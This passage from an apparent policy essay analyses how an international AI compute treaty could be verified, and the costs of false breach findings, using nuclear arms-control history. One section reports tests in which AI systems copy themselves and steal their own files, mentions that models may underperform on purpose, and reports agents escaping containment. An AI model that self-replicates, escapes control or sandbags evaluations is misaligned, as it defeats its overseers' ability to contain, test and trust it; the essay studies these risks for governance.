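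A state that wants to cheat will also look for the verifier's weakest point. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that developers made their declared models as they claimed, that the test results are genuine, that known data centres account for all their work, and that nobody has hidden data centres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verifier would catch 95%, 90%, 80% and 30% of violations in these four areas. The average is about 74%, but a state that knew the figures would build a hidden data centre and face a 30% chance of detection. That is below the 37% needed for deterrence in the earlier example, and raising the 95% to 99% would not deter the state either.

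Baker and colleagues propose covering these tasks with six largely independent layers of evidence: features inside chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In the table, each layer is assumed to catch half of all violations, have a 5% false-alarm rate and err independently of the others.

| Rule for raising the overall alarm | Detection probability | False-alarm rate |
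|---|---|---|
| One layer on its own | 50% | 5% |
| At least one of the six layers | 98% | 26% |
| At least two of the six layers | 89% | 3% |

Requiring two layers of verification to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed breaches than relying on one. This is the best reason for optimism about AI verification, because no single method has to be very good. But the layers' mistakes might well be related. A government that controls a site may also control its staff and its electricity supplier, so it could defeat several layers together. An unusual but legal job could also set off several layers at once.

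Many anomalies will have innocent causes. The IAEA's examples of possible anomalies include a lost seal, an unreported change to a plant's design and a refusal to let inspectors in. A worker may have broken a seal by accident or in an emergency. The agency accepts that an anomaly in its seals or cameras doesn't necessarily mean that any material is missing, and it measures the material to find out. Data centres will also have innocent anomalies, such as a failed sensor or a job that an engineer has mislabelled.

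An AI verifier may find these anomalies harder to resolve. Inspectors can measure a container of plutonium again, but they may have nothing left to check after a computation finishes if the operator has deleted its records. The tamper-evident records in Daley's scheme would reduce this problem.

### The dispute over self-replication

Researchers have already disagreed publicly about whether AI has crossed a red line. In December 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed the red line on self-replication. Both ran on fairly modest models. The system using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%. In 2025 the group reported that 11 of the 32 systems it had tested could do this, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

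The researchers had told the systems to replicate and had given them suitable tools and access to the models' files. Under these conditions, much of the task is copying files and starting a program. To spread beyond its developer's control, a system would also have to get its files past security, find computers to run on and keep its copies going.

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for these harder steps. It has 20 groups of tasks, and AISI counted a pass if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time in 15 of the groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers, and could steal their own files when security was simple, but they struggled with identity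 checks and with keeping copies running reliably. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

Both sets of results can be right because they concern different questions. The Fudan tests show that some systems can copy themselves when a person asks them to and prepares the machine. IDAIS's red line concerns copying without explicit human approval and assistance, and the Fudan researchers provided both, so a verifier that treated their result as proof of a breach would probably be wrong. The result would be stronger evidence under a treaty that banned the ability to self-replicate, because testers can hardly measure an ability without asking the system to use it.

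RepliBench could also lead a verifier to underestimate a model. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it performed badly on purpose. An escaped system might also have thousands of attempts instead of the ten allowed in the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so even a secure test of the right model may not establish what governments want to know.

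AISI reported more worrying results in December 2025. Success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%, although it still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. Models have improved considerably since then. The agents that escaped containment at OpenAI in July 2026 reached another company's infrastructure, which takes some of the same skills as self-replication. A reassuring result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about a model released in late 2026. A verifier would need to run the tests again on the particular model, after agreeing with its developer which files the model could reach, what instructions it would get and how long a copy would have to survive to count.

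## What a false finding would cost

Suppose the chips in the suspicious data centre really were serving paying customers, and the secretariat declares a breach anyway. The accused government, which knows it complied, loses market access, is publicly disgraced, and learns that complying doesn't protect it. The harm of a false finding (F in the threshold formula) depends on what both governments do next.

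### From a false finding to a resumed race

At first, the accused government would probably retaliate, perhaps by shutting out foreign companies or inspectors. If the dispute grew, that government might stop declaring its training runs, and its rival would then have little reason to continue. Daley's article in War on the Rocks assumes that both states accept monitoring because a surprise could force them into a costly emergency effort to catch up. Without declarations, each state would have to guess what the other was building. A government that guessed high would press its laboratories to work faster and test less, and might consider sabotaging the other side's data centres.

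The table puts invented numbers on these steps. Each chance in the second column assumes that the step above it has already happened.

| Step | Chance after the previous step | Overall chance | Added harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 50% | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Withdrawal from the treaty | 30% | 15% | 20 | 3 |
| Race with less safety work | 60% | 9% | 100 | 9 |
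| Sabotage or force | 10% | 0.9% | 1,000 | 9 |

The expected harm is 23.5 units, and the two least likely steps account for about three-quarters of it. Anyone who counted only the sanctions and the disgrace would therefore set F far too low. If the two governments reduced the chance of withdrawal after retaliation from 30% to 10%, the total would fall to 9.5, because the later steps would also become less likely.

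### Cooperation with unreliable evidence

A verifier that tests often will eventually raise an alarm against a compliant party. With quarterly tests and a 5% false-alarm rate, a compliant party has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over three years, the same as the plutonium plant had over twelve monthly tests. With two compliant parties, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 71%.

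States may need to respond even to alarms they believe are false, for a reason the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter explained in 1984. They studied companies that secretly agree to keep prices high by limiting production. Each company sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a fall in price could mean that somebody cheated or that customers bought less. The companies can sustain the agreement by competing fiercely for a fixed period whenever the price drops below a set level. If the threat works, nobody cheats and every price war results from weak demand. The companies know this but must fight anyway, because otherwise nothing would deter cheating. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied similar reasoning to arms races in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990).

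A version for the compute treaty shows how much punishment of innocent states this could require. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state gains 3 units a quarter from its rival's restraint and gives up 1 by restraining itself. Each gets 2 units when both comply and nothing when neither does. The secretariat uses its original power alarm (45% detection, 5% false alarms), and both states suspend the treaty whenever it goes off.

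A state that hides a run saves 1 unit and raises the chance of a suspension by 38 percentage points, slightly less than 40 because the other state might have set off an alarm anyway. If a suspension lasts one quarter, the state loses about 1.8 units, so its expected loss is only 0.7 and it still gains by cheating. If a suspension lasts two quarters, the state loses about 3.3 units, and the expected loss of 1.3 deters the run. But with suspensions that long, two states that never cheated would spend about 16% of their time under suspension, or about 4% if the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%.

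The companies in Green and Porter's model never accuse one another. A treaty could copy this by automatically suspending some benefits after an alarm, without declaring a breach, so that both governments understood the suspension as a consequence of using imperfect instruments. Governments would still have to explain to their citizens why they were punishing a rival that had probably done nothing wrong.

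### How much to forgive

Tit-for-tat is a simpler way to enforce an agreement. Each state complies at first, then does whatever the other seemed to do in the previous quarter. Under this rule, a false alarm can start a long cycle of retaliation. If Washington wrongly thinks Beijing cheated, it ignores the limit for a quarter. Beijing detects this and ignores the limit in the next quarter, and Washington does the same in the quarter after that.

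Suppose the states had a far better alarm, which caught 95% of violations but still had a 5% false-alarm rate. If both states played tit-for-tat, each would have only a 64% chance of complying after three years, and in the long run each would comply in half of all quarters.

Forgiving some alarms helps. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985), Per Molander studied how generous a player can be before others take advantage. With the payoffs above, cheating saves 1 unit and retaliation takes 3 from the cheater. To deter cheating, a state therefore needs to make retaliation at least 33 percentage points more likely after cheating than after compliance.

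| Share of alarms forgiven | Quarters of compliance in the long run | Extra chance of retaliation after cheating | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90 points | Yes |
| One in four | 88% | 68 points | Yes |
| One in two | 95% | 45 points | Yes |
| Three in four | 98%, if nobody exploits it | 23 points | No |

Forgiving half of all alarms nearly restores full compliance without making cheating worthwhile, but only because the alarm is so accurate. With the secretariat's original alarm, retaliation is only 40 percentage points more likely after cheating than after compliance, even if the states forgive nothing, so they could forgive at most one alarm in six.

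A state can also accept punishment when it was at fault. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compare this approach, which they call contrition, with generosity and with a strategy that changes course after any poor result. They found that generous tit-for-tat does very well against players who have not adapted to errors, and that contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation even faster among players who have.

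Contrition suits a government that knows it made a mistake, such as one whose laboratory forgot to declare a run, but it is a poor remedy for a false finding. The errors in Wu and Axelrod's study occur when a player carries out a choice, whereas a falsely accused state did what it meant to do and has nothing to be sorry for. The accuser should show contrition instead, but it will not do so while it still believes the accusation.

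All these strategies work by threatening future losses, so they depend on the states expecting to deal with each other for a long time. A government that thought the next training run would give it a permanent lead could ignore the threat.

### Races with less safety work

Several researchers have modelled what happens when states race for a lasting lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Each team has some ability to build a powerful AI and chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

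Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The figures in the table come from the paper's formulas, applied to two states whose abilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| What the states know | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state's ability | 0% | 50% |
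| Only their own ability | 56% | 67% |
| Both states' abilities | 42% | 67% |

A false finding would probably increase enmity, which makes disaster more likely in every row. If it also ended the exchange of information, each state might know only its own ability instead of both. That would raise the risk from 42% to 56% at an enmity of 0.5, but would make no difference at an enmity of 1.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that giving up safety work reliably speeds a team up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the first assumption and let a weaker state win by luck. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their model, knowing both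 sides' abilities is safer than knowing only one's own, except when small leads matter a lot. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut back on safety to win when they learn they are close.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same line of work finds that a larger gap between the states makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high and safer when it is low.

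In these models, states may lack information, but they never receive a false report. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed, and they give the first atomic bomb as an example. American physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, yet the project went ahead partly because the government did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

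A false finding that China had completed a secret run could affect Washington similarly. In theory, Washington might instead conclude that it was too far behind to compete, which would make the race safer. That seems unlikely, because it has large laboratories of its own and would need to justify its recent public accusation.

### Sabotage on a mistaken belief

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state's survival is at risk if a rival builds a vastly more powerful AI, whether the rival controls it or loses control. They therefore expect the threatened state to attack and disable the project before it succeeds. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects its rivals to wreck its bid for superintelligence has little reason to try.

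The proposal has two attractions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up. Sabotage can also begin with fairly limited steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. States have used such methods before, as when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme with malicious software. The paper suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default unless states agree on something better.

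MAIM's weak point is knowing when to attack. False warnings have troubled nuclear deterrence too, but a missile warning is soon proved right or wrong. A government acting under MAIM has to judge what an unfinished model will be able to do, often from the same power readings and chip counts that the secretariat uses. In the earlier example with 1,000 data centres, the power alarm went off at 58 sites, so a state that sabotaged them all would be attacking 49 compliant ones.

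*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that each side would need to see enough of the other's projects for the arrangement to be stable. But a government that fears sabotage has good reason to hide and protect its data centres, which makes mistakes more likely. *Against racing to AGI* prefers deterrence to racing but warns that AI projects may become very hard to sabotage. States could then stop them only by threatening missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. A strike based on a false finding would be an act of war.

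States could also see an attack where there was none. Large training runs often fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a government expecting sabotage might blame a rival for a crash. Automated defences could make this worse. The Straits Times reports Tianjiao Jiang's warning that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity by itself, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

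Governments have used force on thin evidence of a forbidden weapon. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the Clinton administration said had made an ingredient of VX nerve agent for Osama bin Laden's organisation. The published evidence was one soil sample secretly collected near the factory. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) recounts that no neutral laboratory had confirmed the result, and nobody had tested other soil to rule out a source such as pesticide. The attack drew heavy criticism and a lawsuit from the factory's owner. If the United States attacked China over a false finding of an AI breach, China could strike back in kind, which Sudan could not do.

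### Yellow rain

Tucker mainly discusses US Secretary of State Alexander Haig's accusation in September 1981 that the Soviet Union and its allies were using fungal toxins as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Such use would have broken both the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes three main kinds of evidence. Refugees and soldiers from Laos and Cambodia reported attacks, and US reports listed about 400 of them. Some witnesses handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots and said the spots had fallen from aircraft like rain. Two university laboratories found toxins called trichothecenes in samples from alleged attack sites or victims.

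In January 1982, a British government scientist looked at a yellow sample under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples and found the same in every one. US officials replied that the attackers had added pollen to help the toxins stay in people's lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found two things that did not fit a weapon made in a Soviet factory. The pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf.

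The zoologist Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognised the spots as bee droppings. He and Meselson went to Thailand in 1984 and stood under a swarm that flew almost too high to see and dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Chinese scientists had reported such showers in 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu province mistook them for poison from aircraft. The spots were therefore very weak evidence of an attack, because they were about as likely to appear without one.

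The toxin results were also poorly supported. According to Tucker, a US Army laboratory tested more than 80 samples and British scientists tested about 70, and neither found any trichothecenes. Defenders answered that the samples had been on shelves for months and that the toxins can vanish from a leaf within a week. They also noted that many refugee reports matched separate intelligence about military operations.

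Meselson had been the leading critic since the early 1980s, so his history is partly a defence of his own work. Tucker is more cautious and allows that some other chemical may have been involved. Even so, the public evidence for the charge Haig actually made is very weak. Hmong military leaders in the camps chose which refugees were interviewed, and the interviewers asked leading questions.

In late 1983, US officials said that lethal attacks had fallen sharply and credited American pressure on Moscow. Meselson and his colleagues replied that reports would also fall if the attacks had never happened and interviewers had stopped believing every account. A government that makes a false accusation can easily take the end of the rumours as evidence that its pressure worked.

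### The 150-kiloton limit

The other accusation is closer to the AI case because it began with instrument readings near an agreed limit. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the strength of the seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union.

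The Americans had worked out how to estimate an explosion's size from its seismic waves mainly by using tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet sites weakens them much less, so a Soviet test looked larger than a Nevada test of the same size. The Americans had seen this effect at home. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965.

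In 1977, the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction. They recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, so that they would be unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 units of magnitude and the measured one at about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site. Their formula for large tests, with the correction included, is

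log₁₀(size in kilotons) = 1.25 × (magnitude − correction) − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests under the treaty had a magnitude of about 6.2, which gives very different sizes depending on the correction.

| Correction | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 (official) | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 (measured) | 173 kilotons |

The official correction made a test estimated at 173 kilotons, slightly above the 150-kiloton limit, look more than twice the limit. Evernden and Marsh thought small errors in the method could explain the 23-kiloton excess. Van der Vink and Paine add that all the Soviet tests fell within the range scientists would expect from tests of 150 kilotons or less. The agreements also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

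The reviewers wanted to avoid missing a breach, which is a defensible reason for caution. But they built that caution into their estimate, where officials could mistake it for evidence. An official who saw an estimate of 355 kilotons and then lowered the threshold because nuclear cheating is dangerous would have counted the danger twice. The reviewers could have reported their best estimate and let the government decide how much risk to accept.

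From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact and used them as an argument against the treaty. In 1988, the two countries tested an American method that measures an explosion with a cable buried nearby. Soviet scientists watched in Nevada as the method measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, and Soviet seismologists, who estimated 140 kilotons, agreed.

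### Whether cooperation broke down

Neither accusation ended the agreement it concerned. Throughout the dispute, both countries said they were observing the 150-kiloton limit, although neither had ratified the treaty. Together they carried out roughly 500 underground tests between 1976 and 1990. In 1990, the Bush administration softened the charge, saying "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit, and the US Senate approved the treaty that September. The treaty came with new rules for checking large tests, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) lists as seismic monitoring, measurements near the explosion and an exchange of data about the test sites.

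The Biological Weapons Convention also survived the yellow rain allegations. Countries later agreed on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit sites of suspected chemical weapons use and take their own samples.

The test-limit dispute still did damage, because it helped to delay information that could have exposed the error behind it. The original treaty provided for the two countries to exchange data on past tests once they ratified it, which would have helped to settle the correction. The accusations became a reason not to ratify, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect.

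Van der Vink and Paine also blame the dispute for delaying a complete test ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which favoured tighter limits. Their own account gives reasons to doubt that the accusation was the main cause. They say the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits in any case. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and invited the United States to join it, but the Reagan administration declined.

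These cases suggest that an agreement can survive a false accusation, but they probably make that look easier than it would be for AI. Washington accused Moscow of breaking the test limit but could keep observing it because no penalty followed automatically. Washington also risked little if it was wrong. Both countries had nearly two years to test large new warheads before the limit took effect, so a few tests slightly above 150 kilotons would have gained little. A hidden training run might matter far more, and a government that believed one had happened would find it harder to keep observing the agreement.

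The Cold War rivals also accepted that neither could escape destruction in a nuclear war. Daley notes that some arms control agreements rested partly on this acceptance, and that an AI race may offer no similar reason for restraint because it might produce a lasting monopoly.

### Whether a false finding can be taken back

Supporters of low thresholds can reply that a verifier can withdraw a false finding, lift the sanctions and apologise, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has spread.

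This argument is good when a correction comes quickly. Suppose a false finding does 2 units of harm immediately and 1 more each quarter until the accuser withdraws it, while a missed breach does 90. If the accuser withdraws the finding after six months, its total harm, F, is 4 and the threshold is about 4%. If the accuser takes nine years, as long as the United States spent accusing the Soviet Union of likely test violations, F is 38 and the threshold is about 30%.

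Governments do not seem to withdraw accusations easily. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) notes that the US government was still repeating the yellow rain charge to Congress in 1987, five years after scientists identified the pollen. It had not retracted the charge by 2001 (Tucker) or by 2008 (Meselson and Robinson). A retraction would have meant admitting an embarrassing mistake, and officials said secret evidence supported them. The government changed its wording on the test limit without saying it had been wrong.

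Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that waiting for scientific proof of yellow rain would have endangered thousands of people. He thought the evidence might not have been enough to convict anyone but did justify public concern. His argument supports a warning and an urgent investigation, which would have done less damage if the charge was false, but it does not support declaring that Moscow had broken two treaties.

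A retraction may also come too late. If the accused state has left the treaty and begun its own secret training run, an apology will not make it delete the model. Deaths from a mistaken attack are as permanent as those from a missed breach. The argument that a false finding can be retracted therefore works when the finding leads only to closer inspection, but much less well when it allows sabotage or ends the treaty. States could make retraction more likely by agreeing in advance that data exchanges will continue during a dispute and that every finding will lapse on a fixed date unless the secretariat proves its case again with new evidence.

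## Whether low thresholds become pretexts

A government may make a false accusation because it already wants sanctions on a rival, a look inside the rival's data centres or an excuse to attack them. A low threshold could make such pretexts easier, because an accuser who has to be only 10% confident needs very little evidence. American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a well-known example of a government acting on a very low threshold.

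### Treating 1% as certainty

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind described this briefing in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. According to Suskind, Cheney replied that the government must treat even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb "as a certainty, in terms of our response". Cheney added that this was not about analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* describes this standard as mere suspicion.

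Cheney was right that a 1% chance of a nuclear attack deserves a response, but he left out the harm a response does when there is no plot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an al-Qaeda bomb would do 10,000 units of harm, so ignoring a 1% chance of one has an expected harm of 100. Detaining and questioning the scientists would do 5 units of harm if they were innocent, and bombing Pakistani laboratories would do 1,000. Either would stop a real plot. At 1% confidence, the expected harm from a mistaken response is about 5 for questioning and 990 for bombing, so the expected-cost rule supports questioning and rejects bombing. If the government treats the plot as certain, it sets the chance of a mistake to zero, and both responses look justified.

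No government could follow the doctrine consistently. Suppose intelligence agencies are tracking 50 unrelated suspected plots, each with a 1% chance of being real. The government would have to respond to all 50 as if they were certain, although there is about a 60% chance that none of them is real. In practice, somebody chooses which suspicions get the full response, which makes the doctrine very useful to anyone who wants a pretext. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not treat every 1% threat as a certainty. It argues that, since nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, the doctrine really served to justify ignoring unwanted analysis.

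### The public case for acting first

The US National Security Strategy of September 2002 made a more careful argument. It said that deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union because Soviet leaders were cautious, but could not be expected to work against terrorists willing to die or governments readier to gamble. Lawyers had long accepted that a country could defend itself against an imminent attack, and they usually looked for visible signs such as an army gathering at the border. Because an enemy can hide a nuclear or biological weapon and use it without warning, the Strategy proposed adapting the idea of imminence. It argued that a greater threat makes inaction riskier and strengthens the case for acting first, even when nobody knows the time and place of the attack.

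This is close to the expected-cost argument for a lower threshold, since missing a threat does more harm when the danger is greater. The 2002 National Security Strategy also promised to weigh the consequences of acting, which the one-percent doctrine leaves out, and warned other nations not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression. But it gave no test for telling a pretext from a sincere fear. It accepted uncertainty about when and where an enemy would attack, whereas with the suspicious data centre it is also uncertain whether there is anything to prevent.

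According to WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006), Suskind argues that the one-percent doctrine guided the policies that led to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invading forces never found the stockpiles of banned weapons that American and British leaders had said were there.

### What biased accusers do to evidence

Pretexts also weaken honest accusations. The improved power alarm catches 90% of hidden runs and goes off at 5% of compliant sites, so with a 2% prior, an alarm raises confidence that there is a hidden run to 27%. Suppose that states run their own alarms and other governments see only the accusations, not the readings. If every accuser reports honestly, an accusation is as informative as the alarm.

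If 30% of accusers would accuse regardless of the reading, the chance of an accusation is

at a site in breach: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93

at a compliant site: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.335

The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 2.8, and confidence that an accusation is correct falls from 27% to about 5%. Among 1,000 sites with 20 hidden runs, there would be about 347 accusations, about 328 of them false.

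| Share of accusers who accuse regardless | Likelihood ratio of an accusation | Confidence after an accusation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 27% |
| 5% | 9.3 | 16% |
| 10% | 6.3 | 11% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 5% |

Even one biased accuser in twenty roughly halves the strength of the evidence. A more accurate alarm would hardly help. If the alarm never made a mistake but 30% of accusers would make an accusation regardless of it, an accusation would raise confidence in a breach to only about 6%.

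Publishing the readings would help more, but a biased accuser can choose which ones to publish. If it tests a compliant site 12 times and the errors are independent, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. It can then publish only the alarm. Governments that think it ran a single test will be 27% confident of a breach, when they should be about 4% confident. An accuser should therefore have to hand over every reading, including the ones that showed nothing.

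A low threshold may also attract more accusers of this kind. Suppose an accuser gains 10 units from a successful false accusation and loses 5 units of credibility from a rejected one. The accuser can then expect to gain if the chance of success is above one in three. If a fabricated case would persuade the secretariat 20% of the time under a 75% threshold and 60% of the time under a 20% threshold, the accuser would lose 2 units on average under the higher threshold and gain 4 under the lower one. These figures are invented, but it is hard to see why a lower threshold would make fabrication less attractive unless it came with heavier penalties for abuse.

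A verifier that knows about the bias can allow for it. If 30% of accusers are biased, an accusation alone leaves confidence in a breach at 5%, so a secretariat with a 10% threshold would not make a finding. A secretariat that ignored the bias would put its confidence at 27% and make all 347 findings. But the share of biased accusers is hard to estimate, and a guilty state has reason to call the charge against it a pretext. The problem is worst when the accuser judges its own case, as Cheney's doctrine allowed.

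### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) bases this finding mainly on failures to cooperate. Iran had not credibly explained uranium particles at undeclared locations, and it had not told inspectors where some nuclear material and contaminated equipment had gone. The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution. According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 states voted for it, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained.

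The Board could not rule out a weapons programme, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The passage that Alfapress' *UN* quotes says that the IAEA's inability "to provide assurances that Iran's nuclear program is exclusively peaceful" raises questions for the UN Security Council. Iran, which denies seeking nuclear weapons, called the resolution political. DW reports that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant.

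Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the vote, and the United States followed, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* recounts. Israel must have been planning the attack before the vote, because a large air campaign takes much longer than a day to prepare. The finding may therefore have made the attack easier to defend without causing it, even though the timing makes the finding look like a pretext.

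The governments that drafted the resolution still defend it. In June 2026, they reminded the Board that it had ruled on Iran's failure to deal credibly with critical safeguards concerns (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The Board has since reported Iran to the Security Council for the breach, its first such report in 20 years. On this view, the finding was about Iran's cooperation with inspectors, and what Israel and the United States did afterwards does not make it less accurate. Supporters of the strikes can also point to Iran's 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a figure given by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS. Ordinary power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5%.

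Critics object mainly to the use of force. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the June 2025 strikes and a further American operation in February 2026 as part of a pattern of treating the ban on force as optional. This criticism would hold even if the Board's finding were entirely true.

The case fits poorly with the view that low thresholds create pretexts. The Board had good evidence for the charge it made, since inspectors know when a state has not answered their questions. The attackers acted on a more serious suspicion, which the Board had not declared proved. A well-supported finding on a lesser charge can lend credibility to a response that only the more serious charge would justify.

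An AI treaty that made refusal of access a separate violation could have the same problem. A hostile government could cite the secretariat's 99% confidence that access was refused to justify a response to the hidden run, even though the secretariat was only 36% sure that the run had happened. The secretariat could make this harder by stating, in the same document as its finding of refusal, which graver charges it had not proved and how confident it was in each.

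The strikes also made it harder to find out what Iran had. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that after the Board passed another resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspectors would resume work at the bombed sites. The EU says the IAEA has been unable to verify the 440 kg since June 2025, and that the agency's Director General has reported a loss of "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record of the material. Any later accusation about that uranium will therefore rest on weaker evidence, though a supporter of the strikes could answer that damaging the enrichment plants mattered more than keeping complete records.

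### Motives for an AI accusation

A government does not have to lie for its motives to distort a finding. Suppose it gains B units from a breach finding whether or not the charge is true, perhaps because its own companies take over the accused party's customers. A false finding now costs it F − B, and staying silent about a real breach costs it M + B. It will want a finding whenever

p > (F − B)/(F + M)

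If a false accusation (F) and a missed breach (M) each do 10 units of harm, an impartial secretariat would use a threshold of 50%. A government that gains 8 units from the finding would use 10%, and one that gains more than 10 would make the accusation whatever the evidence. Either government might sincerely describe its low threshold as caution.

Accusing a rival of an AI breach could bring similar commercial gains. Daley suggests suspending reciprocal market access after a breach, which would help the accuser's own firms. An inspection might reveal a competitor's methods. Even a temporary pause could be valuable, because the leading countries are close together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A 30-day pause at the leading American developer's main cluster could therefore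 erase about a sixth of that lead. This is a problem for the response ladder, which allows a pause at fairly low confidence on the assumption that it does limited harm and nobody profits from it.

A government may also want to keep a technology away from foreigners. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* treats this as a sign that the government was starting to take the security risks seriously. A policy of denying technology to rivals would look the same, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of the motive. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had added a new safeguard. This is some evidence against a long-term plan to deny access, but it doesn't rule out other motives, such as wanting to discipline the company.

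Domestic politics can push in the same direction. A leader may gain votes by standing up to a rival and lose them by admitting that an accusation was wrong. A government that wants to escape its own limits can also accuse the other side first, much as American opponents of the nuclear test treaties cited Soviet violations. Fear can also be a motive. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* traces the forecast behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to great powers' fear for their survival. Such powers would fear a rival about to build superintelligence even if it had kept every agreement, so a treaty violation could give them a public reason for an attack they already wanted.

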